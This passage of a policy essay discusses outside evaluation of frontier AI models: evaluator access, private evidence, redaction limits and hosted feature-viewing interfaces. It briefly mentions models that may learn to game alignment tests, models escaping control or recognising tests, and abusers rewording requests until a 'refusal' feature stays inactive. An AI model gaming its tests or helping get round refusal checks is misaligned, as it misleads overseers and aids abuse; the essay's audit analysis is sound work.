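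Relying on so few groups is also risky. METR works at both companies, so a blind spot in its methods could affect both sets of findings. More evaluators would help only if they were competent. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

Researchers can't easily agree on repeatable tests while so much evidence stays private. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field has no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but the models may have learned to game those tests during training. METR has no established standard to check against, as an accountant does, so it has to make a judgement, and other researchers can't improve on that judgement if they can't see the reasons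 for it. Cotra would like more of the evidence to be public before anyone speaks of "verifying" safety.

Anthropic would reply that some details could help malicious actors or speed up competitors. This is a good reason to withhold a recipe for an attack or a new training method, but a weaker one for withholding examples of monitoring failures that the company has fixed. A time limit on redactions, similar to the 90 days that researchers propose for flaw reports, would let others check at least some of the evidence later.

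### People without an invitation

The agreements cover a handful of organisations and still leave out most potential auditors. Much of the work takes place at the companies' offices on their equipment, so a university group in Nairobi or São Paulo would need an invitation and money for travel. An investigative journalist would have trouble accepting a company's right to redact an article. A civil society group that studies discrimination may know more about its subject than any of the current evaluators, but the evaluators' assignments concern catastrophic risk, deception and loss of control. Their work doesn't help the journalist with a question about flattery or the analyst checking an advertising claim.

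Anthropic says evaluators need to have expertise in testing advanced models and to be independent, meaning they shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it. A no-code tool could help a newcomer gain some of that expertise, but it can't provide security clearance, a workspace or the right to publish.

A company could instead offer outsiders a hosted reading interface to a closed model, a simpler version of the secure environment that the EU's data rules describe. Casper and colleagues propose de facto white-box access, which would go further. Among the 2026 agreements, the closest to a trial of a hosted interface is Goodfire's use of its own platform on OpenAI's models. It could show whether the engineering works on a large closed model, but not whether other people could use the interface, because the users are Goodfire's specialists.

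The journalist could use such a page, as they could use the features of an open model, to find kinds of messages worth testing on the ordinary chatbot. These leads would come from the closed model itself, so they would be more likely to hold up than leads from an open model. The final evidence would still be black-box evidence, which Cen and Alur consider the firmest kind.

As with the MIT displays, the company could tamper with what the page shows, for example by leaving out embarrassing features or giving them bland labels. An embedded evaluator could check the page against the full set of features and publish the result. This would be a useful job for METR or Transluce, because people who can see only the page would have more reason to trust it.

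For many outside evaluators, a guaranteed right to send large numbers of prompts would probably be more useful than a view of the model's features. Prompt access would cost the company less, carry less risk of exposing its methods, and suit the generated prompts that did so well in AuditBench. A feature display makes more sense for questions that prompting can't settle, such as whether the model recognises that someone is testing it.

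Even a page without sliders would help some abusers. Someone could keep rewording a harmful request until a "refusal" feature stayed inactive, which would be quicker than guessing from the replies alone. The company could show that feature only to approved users, but auditors who wanted to know why the model refuses some people's harmless requests would then have to apply for access, as they did when Goodfire removed the most sensitive features from its preview.
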